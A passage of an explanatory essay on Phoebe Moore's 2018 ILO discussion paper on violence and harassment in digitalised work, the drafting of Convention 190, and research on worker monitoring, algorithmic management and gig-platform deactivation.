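# Phoebe Moore's 2018 ILO report on violence and harassment in digitalised work

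## How the report came to be written, 2015–2018

Phoebe V. Moore's *The threat of physical and psychosocial violence and harassment in digitalized work* (2018) is a 40-page discussion paper on the violence and harassment that workers may face as employers adopt digital technology to manage work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers jointly set labour standards, published it in Geneva through its Bureau for Workers' Activities (ACTRAV), which serves trade unions. Its stated purpose was to inform the debate at the ILO's annual conference in June 2018, where delegates first discussed an international standard on violence and harassment at work. A year later, the debate led to Convention 190, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it.

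A discussion paper has no legal force. The ILO also prints a notice in its publications, including *Meeting of Experts on Violence against Women and Men* (2016), that authors are responsible for the opinions in their signed studies. This account does not draw on the paper's full text. It relies on the catalogue record, the Future of Work Hub's summary of the paper, the slides of Moore's *Use and misuse of modern technologies for monitoring workers*, which carry the paper's title and ACTRAV's name, and her other writings, which appear under their own titles. The Hub summarises the paper as a call for caution to businesses, which are quickly adopting digital methods of management and should not build new hierarchies in which profit comes before people.

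Moore, of the University of Leicester, came to the subject through quantified work, researchers' term for measuring workers with data that devices and software collect. OpenMind's *Phoebe V. Moore*, a short biography, lists her book *The Quantified Self in Precarity* and notes the interest that the ILO, the European Parliament and the EU's workplace safety agency took in her research. She states her theoretical position most plainly in *On work and machines* (2018), an essay from the same year as the ILO paper. There she traces wearable trackers in Amazon and Tesco warehouses, GPS tracking of couriers and the apps that manage gig work (work that people obtain through online platforms) back to Frederick Taylor and Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, who timed and measured workers' movements to find the most productive ones. Drawing on Marx, she argues that numbers seem to reveal what work is but hide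 the parts that nobody can count, including suffering. A writer with this background will tend to look for harm more in how employers organise work than in the conduct of a particular bully. When the process began, it was undecided whether the ILO's new standard would cover harm of that sort.

### How the ILO makes a standard

The ILO is the only specialised UN agency in which governments, employers' organisations and workers' organisations are all represented, as the ILO official Eric Stener Carlson explained in *The Concept of Gender-based Violence within the ILO's Report* (2018). All three take part in the annual International Labour Conference, which adopts standards as Conventions or Recommendations. Conventions are treaties that member states can ratify, while Recommendations are non-binding guidance that can still influence national law.

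The Governing Body, which also includes all three groups, sets the Conference's agenda. For violence and harassment, it chose the double-discussion procedure, under which the Conference debates a subject in two consecutive years. Before the first debate, the Office, the ILO's permanent secretariat, surveys existing law and sends member states a questionnaire. It then uses the replies to draft proposed conclusions for the delegates to debate.

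ACTRAV's work was separate from this drafting. The Office's Conditions of Work and Equality Department prepared the background paper for the experts and collected the replies to the questionnaire. Research for the union side was carried out during the same period. In March 2017, for instance, the ILO published a report on trade union perspectives on workplace violence. The building workers' federation BWI (2017) contributed examples from five countries, and its general secretary welcomed the report as a way for unions to influence the international debate. Moore's paper was also written as material for the union side in a negotiation, and does not represent the ILO's agreed view.

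### From a resolution on gender equality to the 2016 meeting

The proposal for a standard grew out of a 2009 Conference resolution on gender equality that called for a ban on gender-based violence in the workplace. Technology played no part in its origins. According to the ILO's *Ending violence and harassment against women and men* (2017), the Governing Body considered the proposal at seven sessions. At the last of these, in November 2015, almost every speaker supported it, but employers and some others wanted to settle its scope first. The Governing Body therefore put the item on the agenda for June 2018 and called a meeting of experts for 3–6 October 2016.

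Eight experts from each of the three groups met in Geneva. One of the worker experts, Denise McGuire, president of the British union Prospect, described the week in *The long road to an international agreement on violence* (2016). By her account, the employers' side questioned the evidence and tried to limit any action to physical violence and to the workplace rather than the wider "world of work". On the Wednesday the experts worked until 11 pm but agreed on hardly a paragraph. They finished just after nine the following evening. McGuire had a position to defend, so her account of the employers may be one-sided, though it is consistent with their earlier request to discuss scope.

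If the employers' limits had held, Moore's later paper on digital work would have had little to cover. A narrow definition of the workplace excludes an abusive message that reaches a worker's phone at home, and the pressure of a performance score is not physical violence under any definition.

The experts agreed to treat "violence and harassment" as a single continuum of unacceptable behaviours and practices likely to cause physical, psychological or sexual harm. They counted commuting, work-related social events and the homes of teleworkers as part of the world of work. In November 2016 the Governing Body added the words "and harassment" to the title of the agenda item. The form of the standard remained in dispute. Public Services International, a federation of public-sector unions, reported that workers wanted a Convention and employers preferred a Recommendation.

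### Technology in the preparatory papers

The ILO's background paper for the experts discussed technology briefly, mainly in relation to where violence happens. Its drafters reasoned that a law covering only the physical workplace would miss stalking, assaults on the way to work and cyberbullying. A footnote quoted researchers who thought that work no longer had clear boundaries of time, place and tools, and that this had unsettled employers' and employees' understanding of civility and bullying.

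The same paper also described forty years of change in employment, including the growth of on-call and temporary work and the conversion of employees into self-employed subcontractors. It cited studies from Japan, Quebec and Australia in which temporary workers faced more bullying or unwanted sexual advances than permanent staff. This evidence is relevant to gig workers, whose contracts are often similarly insecure, but the studies were about contracts and did not isolate any effect of apps or algorithms.

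The experts went a little further, calling the inappropriate use of technology a source of concern and asking for a standard that could respond to risks from "changing forms of work and technology". The phrase is broad enough to cover software that manages people, though it need not be read that way.

In April 2017 the Office published its survey of law and practice, Report V(1), with the questionnaire attached and replies due by 22 September 2017. The ILO's researchers had examined the rules of 80 countries. On cyberbullying, they cited a study of staff at selected British universities, which found bullying by email, text and web posts as common as conventional bullying, and a Trades Union Congress survey in which one woman in twenty said she had been sexually harassed by email or online. Such conduct is hard to regulate because the sender is often anonymous and may act outside working premises,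 so it is unclear whether the abuse is related to work. Only six of the countries had legislation addressing cyberbullying, and little of it dealt specifically with workplaces.

The passage closest to Moore's subject is in the report's list of gaps in the law. The ILO wrote that violence and harassment can happen through technology that "blurs the line" between workplaces, homes and public spaces. Only 14 of the 80 countries had labour laws that explicitly applied beyond the physical place of work. In 24, the laws applied only there, and in the remaining 42 the term "workplace" was either undefined or defined too vaguely to support a conclusion.

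In nearly all of this, technology is a channel through which one person mistreats another. The questionnaire took the same approach, with a question on whether the standard should cover situations that arise "through work-related communications" over digital networks. That wording plainly covers a threatening email from a manager, but much less clearly covers a program that counts a warehouse worker's seconds between parcels, since nobody need be communicating anything abusive. Report V(1) provided another possible basis for covering this second kind of harm.

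### Psychosocial risk and structural violence

A psychosocial risk is a risk to health from how work is organised or from social relations at work, such as overload or loss of control over one's tasks. Safety specialists usually treat it as a cause of stress. The ILO reported growing acceptance of the view that some of these risks damage a person's dignity, security or health enough to count as violence and harassment in themselves. Academic writers call this structural violence, meaning harm that comes from how work is organised and doesn't require an individual aggressor. Heavy workloads, rigid routines, low status and little say in decisions can sometimes qualify.

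The idea already appeared in some national rules. Venezuelan law can treat isolating workers, or failing to give them posts that match their skills, as harassment. Official guidance in New Zealand describes "institutional bullying", giving impossible targets, unmanageable caseloads and unrealistic deadlines as examples. The idea extends readily to digital management, because software can impose an impossible target as easily as a supervisor can.

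The questionnaire was more cautious than the discussion that preceded it. It asked whether employers should have to include psychosocial risks in their existing safety systems, and whether workplace risk assessments should consider psychosocial hazards as factors that make violence more likely. Under that approach, the employer must examine and control a crushing workload, whereas on the structural view the workload may itself be the violation. The difference matters because a worker who complains of violence can expect a remedy, while one who reports an unmanaged risk can mainly expect an inspection or a new assessment.

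### Akhtar and Moore's article of 2016

By then, Moore had applied the structural view to technology. Pav Akhtar and Moore's *The psychosocial impacts of technological change in contemporary workplaces* (2016) appeared in ACTRAV's journal, the *International Journal of Labour Research*, in a double issue on psychosocial risks, stress and violence. Akhtar was director of professionals and managers at UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions. The Spanish edition, the *Boletín internacional de investigación sindical*, also lists an article by Elke Ahlers on flexible and remote work, and one by Jane Pillinger. Pillinger's *Psychosocial risks and violence in the world of work* (2016) treated violence and harassment as a psychosocial risk and expressly linked the subject to the debate about an ILO standard. ACTRAV had brought digital work and workplace violence together in one publication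 well before it issued Moore's paper.

Akhtar and Moore argued that new technologies can reduce workers' autonomy and privacy and increase the pace and volume of work, partly because workers now have to build a reputation that an algorithm will register. They thought that women and vulnerable groups were worst affected, and they counted the professionals and managers who use technology most intensively as vulnerable too. A report by the trade news site Data Centre Solutions, *'Always on' employees exhausted by 24/7 digitalised new world of work*, sets out the practices that Akhtar and Moore linked to structural violence.

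Employers use electronic performance monitoring to record what workers do, and they use the records in appraisals and in decisions to hire or dismiss. Tracking can extend to physical activity, stress levels and absence, and Moore and her co-authors feared that it reduces a person to a series of time-stamped actions. Customer ratings, by contrast, come from outside the firm. Uber drivers reported that they could lose their work if their average star rating fell too low. A customer who gives a poor score has done nothing violent and may not know the consequences. Any harm comes from the company's rule of dismissing drivers with low averages, which is why this is perhaps the clearest case for the word "structural".

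Wearable devices often enter the workplace through wellness programmes, so it is unclear how much of the resulting data an employer can see. A driver for the delivery company UPS called the firm's new metrics a "mental whip". The article's remaining theme is "always-on" work, in which employees check their phones up to 150 times a day and feel unable to switch off on holiday or even while asleep. The strain comes from the expectation that someone will answer, so here too no single message has to be abusive.

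The evidence in the Data Centre Solutions article is mostly testimony. The examples of Uber and UPS drivers show that some workers experience these systems as a threat, but not how many do, or how far the technology is to blame rather than the targets managers attach to it. The figure of 150 is an upper limit and reveals little about a typical employee. Moore also said that constant monitoring increases staff turnover and so undermines the productivity employers want from it, but the article gives no turnover or output figures. The argument about harm does not depend on this claim, because a system could raise output and still make people ill.

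The ILO had warned in its background paper that the concept of violence in the world of work could not cover every situation everywhere without losing its specificity. The warning concerned places, but it could also apply to causes. If a full inbox counts as violence, the term may no longer distinguish the conduct that most needs prohibiting. Akhtar and Moore's position is easier to defend for severe cases, such as automated dismissal or targets that nobody can meet safely, than for busy working lives in general. They did not propose banning the technologies, and ended with a checklist of safeguards for negotiation.

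### The replies, and the timing of Moore's paper

By Carlson's count, 85 governments, 29 employers' organisations and 179 workers' organisations replied to the questionnaire. Seventy-nine governments wanted some form of standard and none opposed one outright, while ten employers' organisations did. Forty-eight governments favoured a Convention together with a Recommendation, and 30 favoured a Recommendation alone. Almost all the workers' organisations, 164, favoured the combination, compared with four employers' organisations.

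Moore's paper is dated 2018, too late to have shaped these replies. Its natural readers were the delegates preparing for June, above all those from the unions. According to the ILO's (2025) timeline, the Office published its proposed conclusions in March 2018, so the delegates had a draft to work from. It defined violence and harassment as behaviours and practices with "the aim or effect" of causing physical, psychological, sexual or economic harm. Under that wording, a harmful effect is enough even without intent, and a practice can belong to an organisation as well as to a person. The definition did not mention monitoring or algorithms, and anyone who wanted delegates to read it as covering them first had to show how such systems injure workers.

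## The argument: how monitoring, algorithms and gig work can harm workers

According to the Future of Work Hub, Moore's 2018 paper discussed "emerging evidence" that digitalised work exposes people to a growing range of risks. The Hub does not list these risks, but Moore named several when she cited the ILO paper in *OSH and the Future of Work* (2019), her discussion paper on artificial intelligence for EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work.

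Moore cites it there for the claim that stress, discrimination, precarious employment, musculoskeletal disorders, a possibly faster pace of work and the threat of redundancy have "already been shown" to create psychosocial risks. She counts physical violence among these risks. She cites it again on micromanagement, which closer monitoring makes easier and which she calls a prime cause of stress and anxiety. Another citation concerns the data employers can gather about a worker: keystrokes, websites visited, the number and content of phone calls, the text of emails, social media activity, movements around the office, locations outside it, and tone of voice.

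"Already been shown" is a strong phrase for the evidence available at the time. In her essay on work and machines, from the same year as the ILO paper, Moore noted that little research documented what happens when employers introduce sensory devices. She also ends *OSH and the Future of Work* by conceding that there was "only nascent evidence" of either risks or benefits, because AI at work was still new. Physical violence is the least supported item on her list. The one killing she describes in the EU-OSHA paper is of a passenger, by a driver for the Chinese ride-hailing firm DiDi. The firm uses facial recognition to check drivers' identities, but the driver had managed to log in as his father. The case involved a failed security check and has little to do with how monitoring affects workers.

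Moore is more persuasive on how harm could come about.

### From data collection to overwork

People analytics is the use of data about workers and applicants to guide hiring, appraisal and other personnel decisions. In *OSH and the Future of Work*, Moore reports that about 40% of personnel functions in international companies already used AI. A machine-learning program finds patterns in records of the kind listed above and predicts, for example, who will perform well or who is likely to resign. Managers then act on these predictions, often without being able to explain them, because few people understand how such programs produce their results.

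Using algorithms to make decisions about workers can lead to discrimination. If past managers preferred a certain type of person, a program trained on their decisions will probably reproduce the preference. Moore's example is HireVue. More than 600 companies used its software to score filmed job interviews on what candidates said and how they looked while saying it. The software was meant to reduce interviewers' bias, but candidates who resembled earlier recruits could still get higher scores.

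Moore expects people who already have a job to feel stress when decisions depend on data that they can neither see nor challenge. She also expects them to overwork if they think the data will decide who is laid off, since they don't know what score is good enough and can only try to raise it.

A case in Moore's chapter of *Digital Objects, Digital Subjects* (2019) follows this sequence closely. A woman Moore calls "Ingrid" had worked in a British warehouse for 11 years. In February 2016 her employer began requiring floor staff to wear scanners on their hands. Managers said the devices would show who was making mistakes and needed help. Ingrid said that the scanners also recorded output and breaks, and that the individual consultations managers had promised never took place. Some months later managers warned that they would soon dismiss some temporary staff, and "everybody speeded up". Two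 or three people lost their jobs, partly because of the scanner data. Ingrid thought one of them was lazy and the other two were very good.

Ingrid is a single witness, and she did not know how the managers had interpreted the data. Her account also suggests that much of the pressure came from the threat of dismissal. Managers could have made the same threat without scanners, though it might have had less effect if staff had thought nobody was tracking their work.

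In the ILO working paper *AI Systems at Work*, Karimova (2026) cites a survey of 1,273 American workers. Among those who said their employer monitored their productivity electronically "all the time", 46% agreed that they worked too fast, compared with 15% of those never monitored this way. Of the constantly monitored group, 53% felt anxious at work all or some of the time, but Karimova gives no comparable figure for unmonitored workers. The survey cannot show whether monitoring caused the difference in pace, because employers may choose to monitor jobs that were already the fastest, such as warehouse picking and call-centre work.

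### From ratings to unsafe speed

On gig platforms, much of the data comes from customers' ratings. The platform's software combines these with other records, such as how many jobs the worker has accepted, into a profile that affects how much work they get. If the profile is poor, the platform can deactivate the worker, which means they lose access to the app and can no longer work there.

Moore points out in *OSH and the Future of Work* that a rating does not reflect a worker's health, duties at home or bad luck on the day. Couriers who want to protect their ratings therefore have reason to accept more jobs than is healthy and to rush them. Platforms usually register couriers as self-employed, so those who stop work because of illness or injury get no sick pay.

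Hurrying can be physically dangerous for riders. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms and wrote a well-known book on the damage they can do, told Moore she had watched Deliveroo riders speed past in the rain, and thought that platforms built around speed and efficiency were pushing them to cycle fast in unsafe weather. This is plausible, but O'Neil inferred it from what she saw in the street, and Moore gives no accident rates. Moore writes that the intensity of delivery work "has been proven to create OSH risks" (occupational safety and health), but follows this only with the UPS driver's remark about a "mental whip", which concerned a conventional delivery company.

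Later researchers have tested parts of this argument. In *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation*, Martín, Jelenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 publications on algorithmic management, the use of software to make or support management decisions such as allocating work and rating, disciplining or dismissing workers. In one survey of 962 gig workers, most of them American, those more exposed to pay set by algorithm also felt more pressed for time. In another, of 307 gig workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, burnout was more common among people who felt insecure or thought the algorithm treated them unjustly. In that survey, pay set by algorithm also had the strongest positive link with engagement. The two findings on pay are compatible because the same system can both motivate and hurry workers. Neither survey measured riding speed or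 crash rates.

### Platform work at home

Moore attributes the risks of online gig work, such as translation, design or labelling images, to its hours and isolation. Platforms connect clients and workers around the clock. Women, who do more of the housework and childcare, fit paid tasks around these duties, often late in the day. They also spend unpaid time building a reputation and learning skills. They deal with clients from home, without the legal protection that comes with office work.

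Moore takes her figures on working hours from a 2017 survey of online gig workers in developing countries by the ILO researchers Rani and Furrer. The women surveyed spent about 25.8 hours a week on platforms, of which 5.8 were unpaid. At that ratio, an advertised rate of $5 an hour works out to about $3.90 for each hour worked. About 76% of the women worked between 6 pm and 10 pm, and 51% between 10 pm and 5 am. In African countries 32% of the women had small children, and in Latin America 42% did.

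These figures are good evidence that the work is badly paid and falls at awkward times. They are weaker evidence of a difference between the sexes, because Moore gives no corresponding hours for men, and they do not measure harassment or health. Moore links the hours to violence through the ILO's 2016 background paper, which counts unsocial hours as a risk factor. The risk is easy to understand for a shop assistant alone with customers late in the evening. But a woman labelling images at midnight meets no customers in person, so any danger would have to come from clients online or from someone in her own home. Moore raises the possibility of domestic violence but has no data on it.

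Abuse by clients is better documented. D'Cruz and Noronha's 2016 case study of Indian online workers, as Moore summarises it in *OSH and the Future of Work*, found that clients made racist and offensive comments on the platforms. Workers in richer countries also blamed Indian workers for undercutting prices. This is harassment in the ordinary sense, with one person mistreating another, whereas unpaid hours or a punishing pace could count only as structural violence. As a case study, it can show that such abuse happens but not how often. The study's title, "Positives outweighing negatives", also suggests a more favourable view of the work overall than Moore's summary does.

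Some of the tasks are distressing in themselves. Moore mentions content moderators, who sift through large sets of images to remove the offensive ones, with very little relief or protection.

### The Dutch tracking study

Moore did her own fieldwork on monitoring in an office in the Netherlands in 2015 and 2016. A multinational was absorbing a small firm of real estate and work design consultants, and the smaller firm set up a project to track its staff during the change. Moore, Piwek and Roper (2018) write in *The Quantified Workplace* that the project aimed to find out how employees could manage their own productivity and resilience through greater self-awareness and healthier habits.

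The firm offered Fitbit activity trackers to up to 50 employees. About 35 took one, and around 25 took part at various points in the year. Participants also had software to record their productivity, and they received emails on working days asking them to rate their productivity, well-being and stress. Moore interviewed them periodically.

*Digital Objects, Digital Subjects* reports that comments expressing concern about the personal data that management could see rose from three in the first interviews to 21 in the last. The average number of steps recorded fell by 30% within three months, by half within six, and by 75% by the end. One participant concluded that it was better to change one's behaviour "based on your feelings rather than a device".

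Moore interprets the decline as resistance, as she also does in the article *Tracking Affective Labour for Agility in the Quantified Workplace*. She is probably right about some participants, since they left the project over privacy. But people also stop wearing fitness trackers because they get bored with them. Some of these employees doubted the Fitbit's accuracy, and one complained of filling in the forms without learning whether the answers were good. The merger could also have made anyone more wary of management. Moore describes no comparison group, and the company did not give her its data on whether more activity went with higher productivity or billing.

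The study shows unease and declining participation, but not that tracking made anyone ill. In *The Quantified Self in Precarity*, a post announcing her book of that name, Moore (2017) makes the much stronger claim that quantification at work leads to high staff turnover, stress and anxiety. However, the Dutch conditions were mild. The employees had volunteered and could leave the tracker in a drawer, while Ingrid had to wear her scanner to keep her job.

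### Is the technology to blame?

In *OSH and the Future of Work*, Moore argues that harm comes from how employers implement technology, not from the technology itself. She gives examples of technology helping workers and harming them. At a company making optical parts, AI took over the task of checking images of tiny chips for faults, which had required a worker to sit still for hours and risk eye strain and musculoskeletal disorders. A "cobot", a robot that works alongside people, can adapt to a worker's pace or force the worker to keep up with its own. Officials of IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, told Moore that stress tended to rise when companies brought in new systems without enough training or discussion.

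Several of the studies that Martín and colleagues reviewed suggest that the effects of monitoring and algorithmic management depend on how they are used. Among 269 Chinese gig workers, monitoring that only observed them was associated with lower trust and engagement, while monitoring that included requests for their feedback had a beneficial effect. In a survey of 412 people doing small online tasks, those who felt that the platform's evaluation reduced them to a number found their work less meaningful, whereas automatic task assignment was associated with more meaningful work. Evaluation and task assignment are both forms of algorithmic management, so a general judgement about algorithms would miss this difference.

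In an experiment included in the review, researchers presented 1,362 Chinese food-delivery riders with one of four scenarios, which varied in how far software rather than people decided how to handle customer complaints. Giving software a larger role reduced the riders' commitment to good service. When there was little human review, riders also tended to see the system as an obstacle, which led to frustration and stress. Because the researchers varied the scenarios themselves, the experiment supports a causal conclusion more firmly than a survey can. However, the riders were reacting to a described situation, and commitment to service is not a measure of health.

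Making these systems more transparent does not necessarily help workers. In the survey of 962 gig workers, the link between pay set by algorithm and time pressure was just as strong when workers found the system transparent, perhaps because knowing how a bonus works does not give them more time to meet a deadline.

Moore's distinction between a technology and its implementation also has a weakness, because if any bad result counts as poor implementation, no evidence could count against the technology. The distinction is hard to draw on a gig platform, where the rule that cuts off low-rated drivers is part of the product. Moore's point applies best to equipment that an employer can use in more than one way, such as the cobot.

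### Larger surveys and reviews since 2022

In 2022 EU-OSHA surveyed some 27,000 workers. Of those who reported violence or harassment at work, 64% used desktop computers, compared with 59% of the others, according to OSHwiki, the agency's online reference work. Its editors take this as a sign that some digital technologies increase exposure to violence, though they admit they don't know how much of the difference relates to online abuse. This is weak support for Moore, because the gap is small and using a desktop computer is very different from being managed by software. The gap could also reflect the kinds of jobs people do, since receptionists and benefits officers, for instance, use computers and also face angry members of the public.

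OSHwiki describes a way chatbots could harm workers that Moore's account of chatbots leaves out. When a chatbot handles the easy enquiries, staff are left with the complicated ones, and with customers whom a badly designed system may already have frustrated. This could increase abuse of workers by the public, even if the employer doesn't monitor them.

Annarosa Pesole's separate analysis of the same survey is closer to Moore's subject. Martín and colleagues report that Pesole found more psychosocial risks where algorithmic management was more common. Because this association comes from a large number of workers in many jobs, it is harder to dismiss than a few testimonies, but it cannot show whether the software or the stressful job came first.

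Martín and colleagues' review is the broadest of these sources. The team, from eight national safety institutes, screened more than 600 records and selected 33 journal articles and six reports, all from 2022 to 2024. They conclude that algorithmic management raises demands on workers and reduces their control and social contact, and that this imbalance intensifies stress, burnout, and violence or harassment.

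Support for the parts of that conclusion is uneven. Nine of the studies are quantitative studies of platforms, which mostly measure time pressure, burnout, trust, engagement or the meaning of work. None has violence or harassment as its main outcome, as the review describes them. The closest is a study of Instacart shoppers, whose hurry often led to tension with store employees. Most of the nine rely on workers' reports of both the algorithm and their own state of mind, and workers who are already burnt out may judge an algorithm more harshly. The reviewers also checked whether each candidate article identified an association between algorithmic management and risks to workers, so studies that found no association may have been less likely to be included.

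Karimova acknowledges that research on the subject is still limited, and deliberately leaves aside the benefits of AI for safety. Yet she writes that AI "is responsible for" problems with job satisfaction, trust, workloads and motivation, when the surveys she cites show only that these problems correlate with intensive monitoring. To establish causation, researchers would need to follow workers before and after an employer introduces a system, and compare them with similar workers elsewhere.

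The number of people affected is also uncertain. Karimova cites a survey of 6,047 managers in six high-income countries, 74% of whom said that their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. Martín and colleagues describe a survey of workers by the European Commission's research centre, which graded how far digital monitoring and algorithmic management shaped their jobs. The centre classed 1.3% of German workers and 6.1% of Spanish workers as strongly affected. The two surveys measure different things, since a firm can have a monitoring tool that hardly affects most of its staff. Gig work, the subject of most of the research in the review, was the main job of roughly 1.4% to 2.3% of European workers in 2017 and 2018.

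Digital Watch's *ILO report warns of rising workplace risks amid digital transformation* gives a later ILO estimate that links psychosocial risks at work to more than 840,000 deaths a year. That estimate covers long hours, job insecurity and harassment from all causes, so it cannot be used to measure the harm done by monitoring or algorithms.

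## What Convention 190 took up, 2018–2019

Little of this research existed when the Conference's committee on violence and harassment began work in May 2018. Its members had to settle the more basic questions of whether the standard would bind states and how broadly it would define violence and harassment. Their answers would also determine how much digital work the standard could cover.

### The first discussion, June 2018

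Workers' delegates and a large number of governments wanted a Convention. The employers' group would support at most a Recommendation, according to *ILO calls for an international Convention on violence and harassment* by the IUF, the food workers' federation. Some business leaders, including Arianna Huffington and Paul Polman, disagreed with the group and wrote to the International Organisation of Employers asking it to back the proposal, according to the law firm Penningtons' article *Will #metoo lead to a global treaty that effectively tackles violence*.

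On 8 June the Conference resolved to work towards a Convention with an accompanying Recommendation, and to hold the second debate in 2019. The domestic workers' federation IDWF reported in *ILC107* that all three parties had agreed to this, which is hard to reconcile with the "strong opposition" that the IUF described. The ILO's report to governments after the session, reprinted in NTUC Philippines' *A Compendium of Materials* (2018), suggests an explanation. It said that a "clear majority" carried the decision on form and that all parties wanted to reach an agreement, so the employers could lose on the form of the standard and still stay in the negotiation.

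The committee argued at length over whether to define violence and harassment together or separately, and over which behaviours to name. It kept a single concept but replaced the experts' word "continuum" with "range", to make clear that a single act can count as well as an escalating series. The committee ran out of time before reaching the later provisions, which the ILO then placed in the draft Recommendation, where they stayed in square brackets, neither accepted nor rejected.

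The employers' main argument was that the broad meanings of "violence and harassment", "worker" and "world of work", taken together, would make them answerable for events they could not prevent. The Greek employers' federation SEV set out the case in detail that autumn. It objected to including people who were not performing work, to legal duties concerning domestic violence, and to obligations that small and family businesses might be unable to meet. It also thought the single definition would discourage governments from ratifying the convention, because almost none had a similar one in national law. The ILO had reported an agreement on that definition, but SEV said it was the result of a stalemate.

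None of SEV's nine main concerns mentions monitoring, ratings or algorithms. The argument about control is also much weaker for these practices, because an employer can change the targets in its own software but may have no way of stopping an assault on a commuter train.

### Adoption and ratification

By the time the Conference met again in June 2019, the employers had changed their position. Their leader, Mthunzi Mdwaba, said they supported a binding Convention but warned that they would not tolerate negotiations that ignored their concerns. The News International's *Head of UN labour agency backs anti-harassment steps* reports that they still wanted a more precise definition of specific offences and were uneasy about responsibility for abuse away from the workplace.

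The Conference adopted both texts on 21 June 2019. Each member state can send two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, all with equal votes. Nearly 440 delegates voted for the Convention, seven voted against and 30 abstained. The Recommendation passed by 397 votes to 12, with 44 abstentions, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *ILO Adopts First Convention Addressing Workplace Violence and Harassment*. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations recorded that the country's employer delegate voted for the Convention and abstained on the Recommendation.

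The treaty kept the single definition of violence and harassment, but the employers won several qualifications. National laws may define the two separately. Employers need only take steps "commensurate with their degree of control", and some of their duties apply only so far as is reasonably practicable. After the first discussion, the ILO had asked governments whether the Recommendation should include an illustrative list of behaviours or forms of violence and harassment. The adopted text has no such list, so it does not settle whether a punishing performance target counts as violence and harassment.

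The Convention was to come into force a year after two states had ratified it. Uruguay and Fiji did so in June 2020, and it came into force on 25 June 2021, according to the ILO's standards database (*Violence and Harassment Convention, 2019 (No. 190)*, 2019). *ILO urges member states to ratify Violence and Harassment Convention* (Tilo, 2026) reported that 58 countries had ratified it by 24 November 2026. That is just under a third of the ILO's 187 members. The list in the Dutch government's treaty database (*Convention concerning the elimination of violence and harassment*) includes the United Kingdom, where "Ingrid" wore her scanner. As of the end of April 2026, it did not include the United States, China, India or the Netherlands, the site of Moore's tracking study.

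### What the treaty covers

The ILO's *Eliminating Violence and Harassment in the World of Work* (2019) prints the Convention and Recommendation together. Article 1 of the Convention defines violence and harassment as "a range of unacceptable behaviours and practices, or threats thereof". Even a single occurrence can count if it is meant to cause, causes or is likely to cause physical, psychological, sexual or economic harm. The March 2018 draft already did not require intent, and the final wording also covers harm that is only likely.

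Gender-based violence and harassment includes conduct that disproportionately affects people of one sex or gender, even if nobody targeted them for that reason. This could matter for the women Moore described who do online gig work late at night, though they would still have to show that a practice was unacceptable and that it affected women more than men.

Article 2 protects people who work "irrespective of their contractual status", along with trainees, volunteers, jobseekers, job applicants and workers whose employment has ended. The treaty therefore covers self-employed couriers and job candidates whose filmed interviews are scored by software.

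Article 3 lists where and when the Convention applies. Besides workplaces, the list includes commuting, work trips, employer-provided housing and places where workers eat, rest or wash. Clause (d), the treaty's only express reference to digital technology, adds violence and harassment that occurs "through work-related communications, including those enabled by information and communication technologies". The clause extends the places and channels the Convention covers but does not change the definition of violence and harassment in Article 1. An automated message that cuts off a worker's access is arguably a work-related communication, though that alone does not make it harassment.

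Article 9 requires states that ratify the Convention to pass laws making employers take preventive steps. Employers must consider violence and harassment "and associated psychosocial risks" when they manage health and safety, and must identify hazards with workers' participation. The non-binding Recommendation advises that risk assessments pay particular attention to hazards arising from working conditions, work organisation and human resource management, as well as from customers and from abuse of power. It also suggests special measures for work where exposure may be more likely, such as night work, isolated work and transport.

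These provisions come close to Moore's subject but do not mention algorithms. A system that allocates shifts or ranks staff is part of work organisation and human resource management in the ordinary sense of those terms. However, the Recommendation, like the ILO's 2017 questionnaire, treats these as factors that make violence and harassment more likely. It does not classify them as violence in themselves.

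### The case of a deactivated courier

Suppose a courier's average rating falls below the platform's threshold. The software closes the account, and no manager looks at the case.

The platform's rule is probably a practice, because the company applies it to every courier, and people at the company chose the threshold and decided to do without a human check. The definition already has the word "behaviours" for individual conduct, so "practices" ought to add something. In a treaty about violence, though, "practices" could still mean things that people do to one another, such as humiliating new recruits, since drafters sometimes pair words that mean nearly the same thing.

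The Convention does not define "unacceptable", so it is much harder to decide whether the practice meets that description. Businesses routinely stop using contractors who do poor work. If customers had repeatedly complained of stolen food and the courier had been able to answer the complaints, few people would call the deactivation violence. The case is different if customers marked the courier down for a restaurant's delay or for a foreign accent, and the platform offered neither an explanation nor an appeal. The same rule could produce both acceptable and unacceptable results. Article 7 requires each ratifying state to define and prohibit violence and harassment in its own law, so national legislators and courts would have to decide which results are unacceptable.

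The courier has lost income, which is economic harm, and may suffer psychologically as well. But a fair dismissal for misconduct also costs someone their income, so the harm test excludes very little in cases of this kind. Whether the definition covers them depends almost entirely on the word "unacceptable".

If the deactivation qualifies, an in-app warning that an account is at risk might count as a threat. That would also cover couriers who keep their accounts but ride faster to protect them.

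By contrast, when a supervisor sends the courier an abusive text message late at night, that is a behaviour, hardly anyone would defend it, and psychological harm is likely. One message can qualify as violence and harassment, and clause (d) covers it even if the courier is at home, so nobody has to examine how the company organises its work.

SEV proposed separate definitions of violence and harassment. It limited violence to acts or threats involving coercion or arbitrary deprivation of liberty, and left out economic harm. Its definition of harassment required unwanted comment or conduct that creates an intimidating, degrading or offensive environment. The supervisor's message easily fits that definition, but a deactivation notice would probably meet neither. The Conference kept the broader wording, which left the courier's claim arguable.

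Even when a courier has a strong claim, it may be unclear who has to act. Article 2 protects the courier regardless of contract, but Article 9 places the preventive duties on employers, and a self-employed courier may not have one. A government would therefore need to make the platform responsible in national law. If a court then found a violation, the remedies suggested in the Recommendation include reinstatement and orders to change a policy or practice. For a courier, these could mean reopening the account and adding human review. In June 2026 the ILO adopted a separate treaty on gig work (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026).

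### Structural violence or targeted aggression?

In 2019 the ILO commissioned a legal study of online abuse at work from four researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium. The study, *System needs update* (De Stefano, Durri and colleagues, 2020), took the Convention's clause on digital communications as one of its starting points. The researchers explained their approach in a blog post, *Tackling cyberbullying in the world of work*. They define cyberbullying as aggressive behaviour against an individualised victim or group of victims, carried out with information and communication technology in the context of work.

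Their definition is otherwise broad: managers, job-seekers and customers can be victims or perpetrators, whatever their contractual position. The researchers also rethink the common legal requirement that bullying be repeated. Someone may post a humiliating picture only once, but the victim suffers again each time others view or forward it, which the person who posted it may not have intended.

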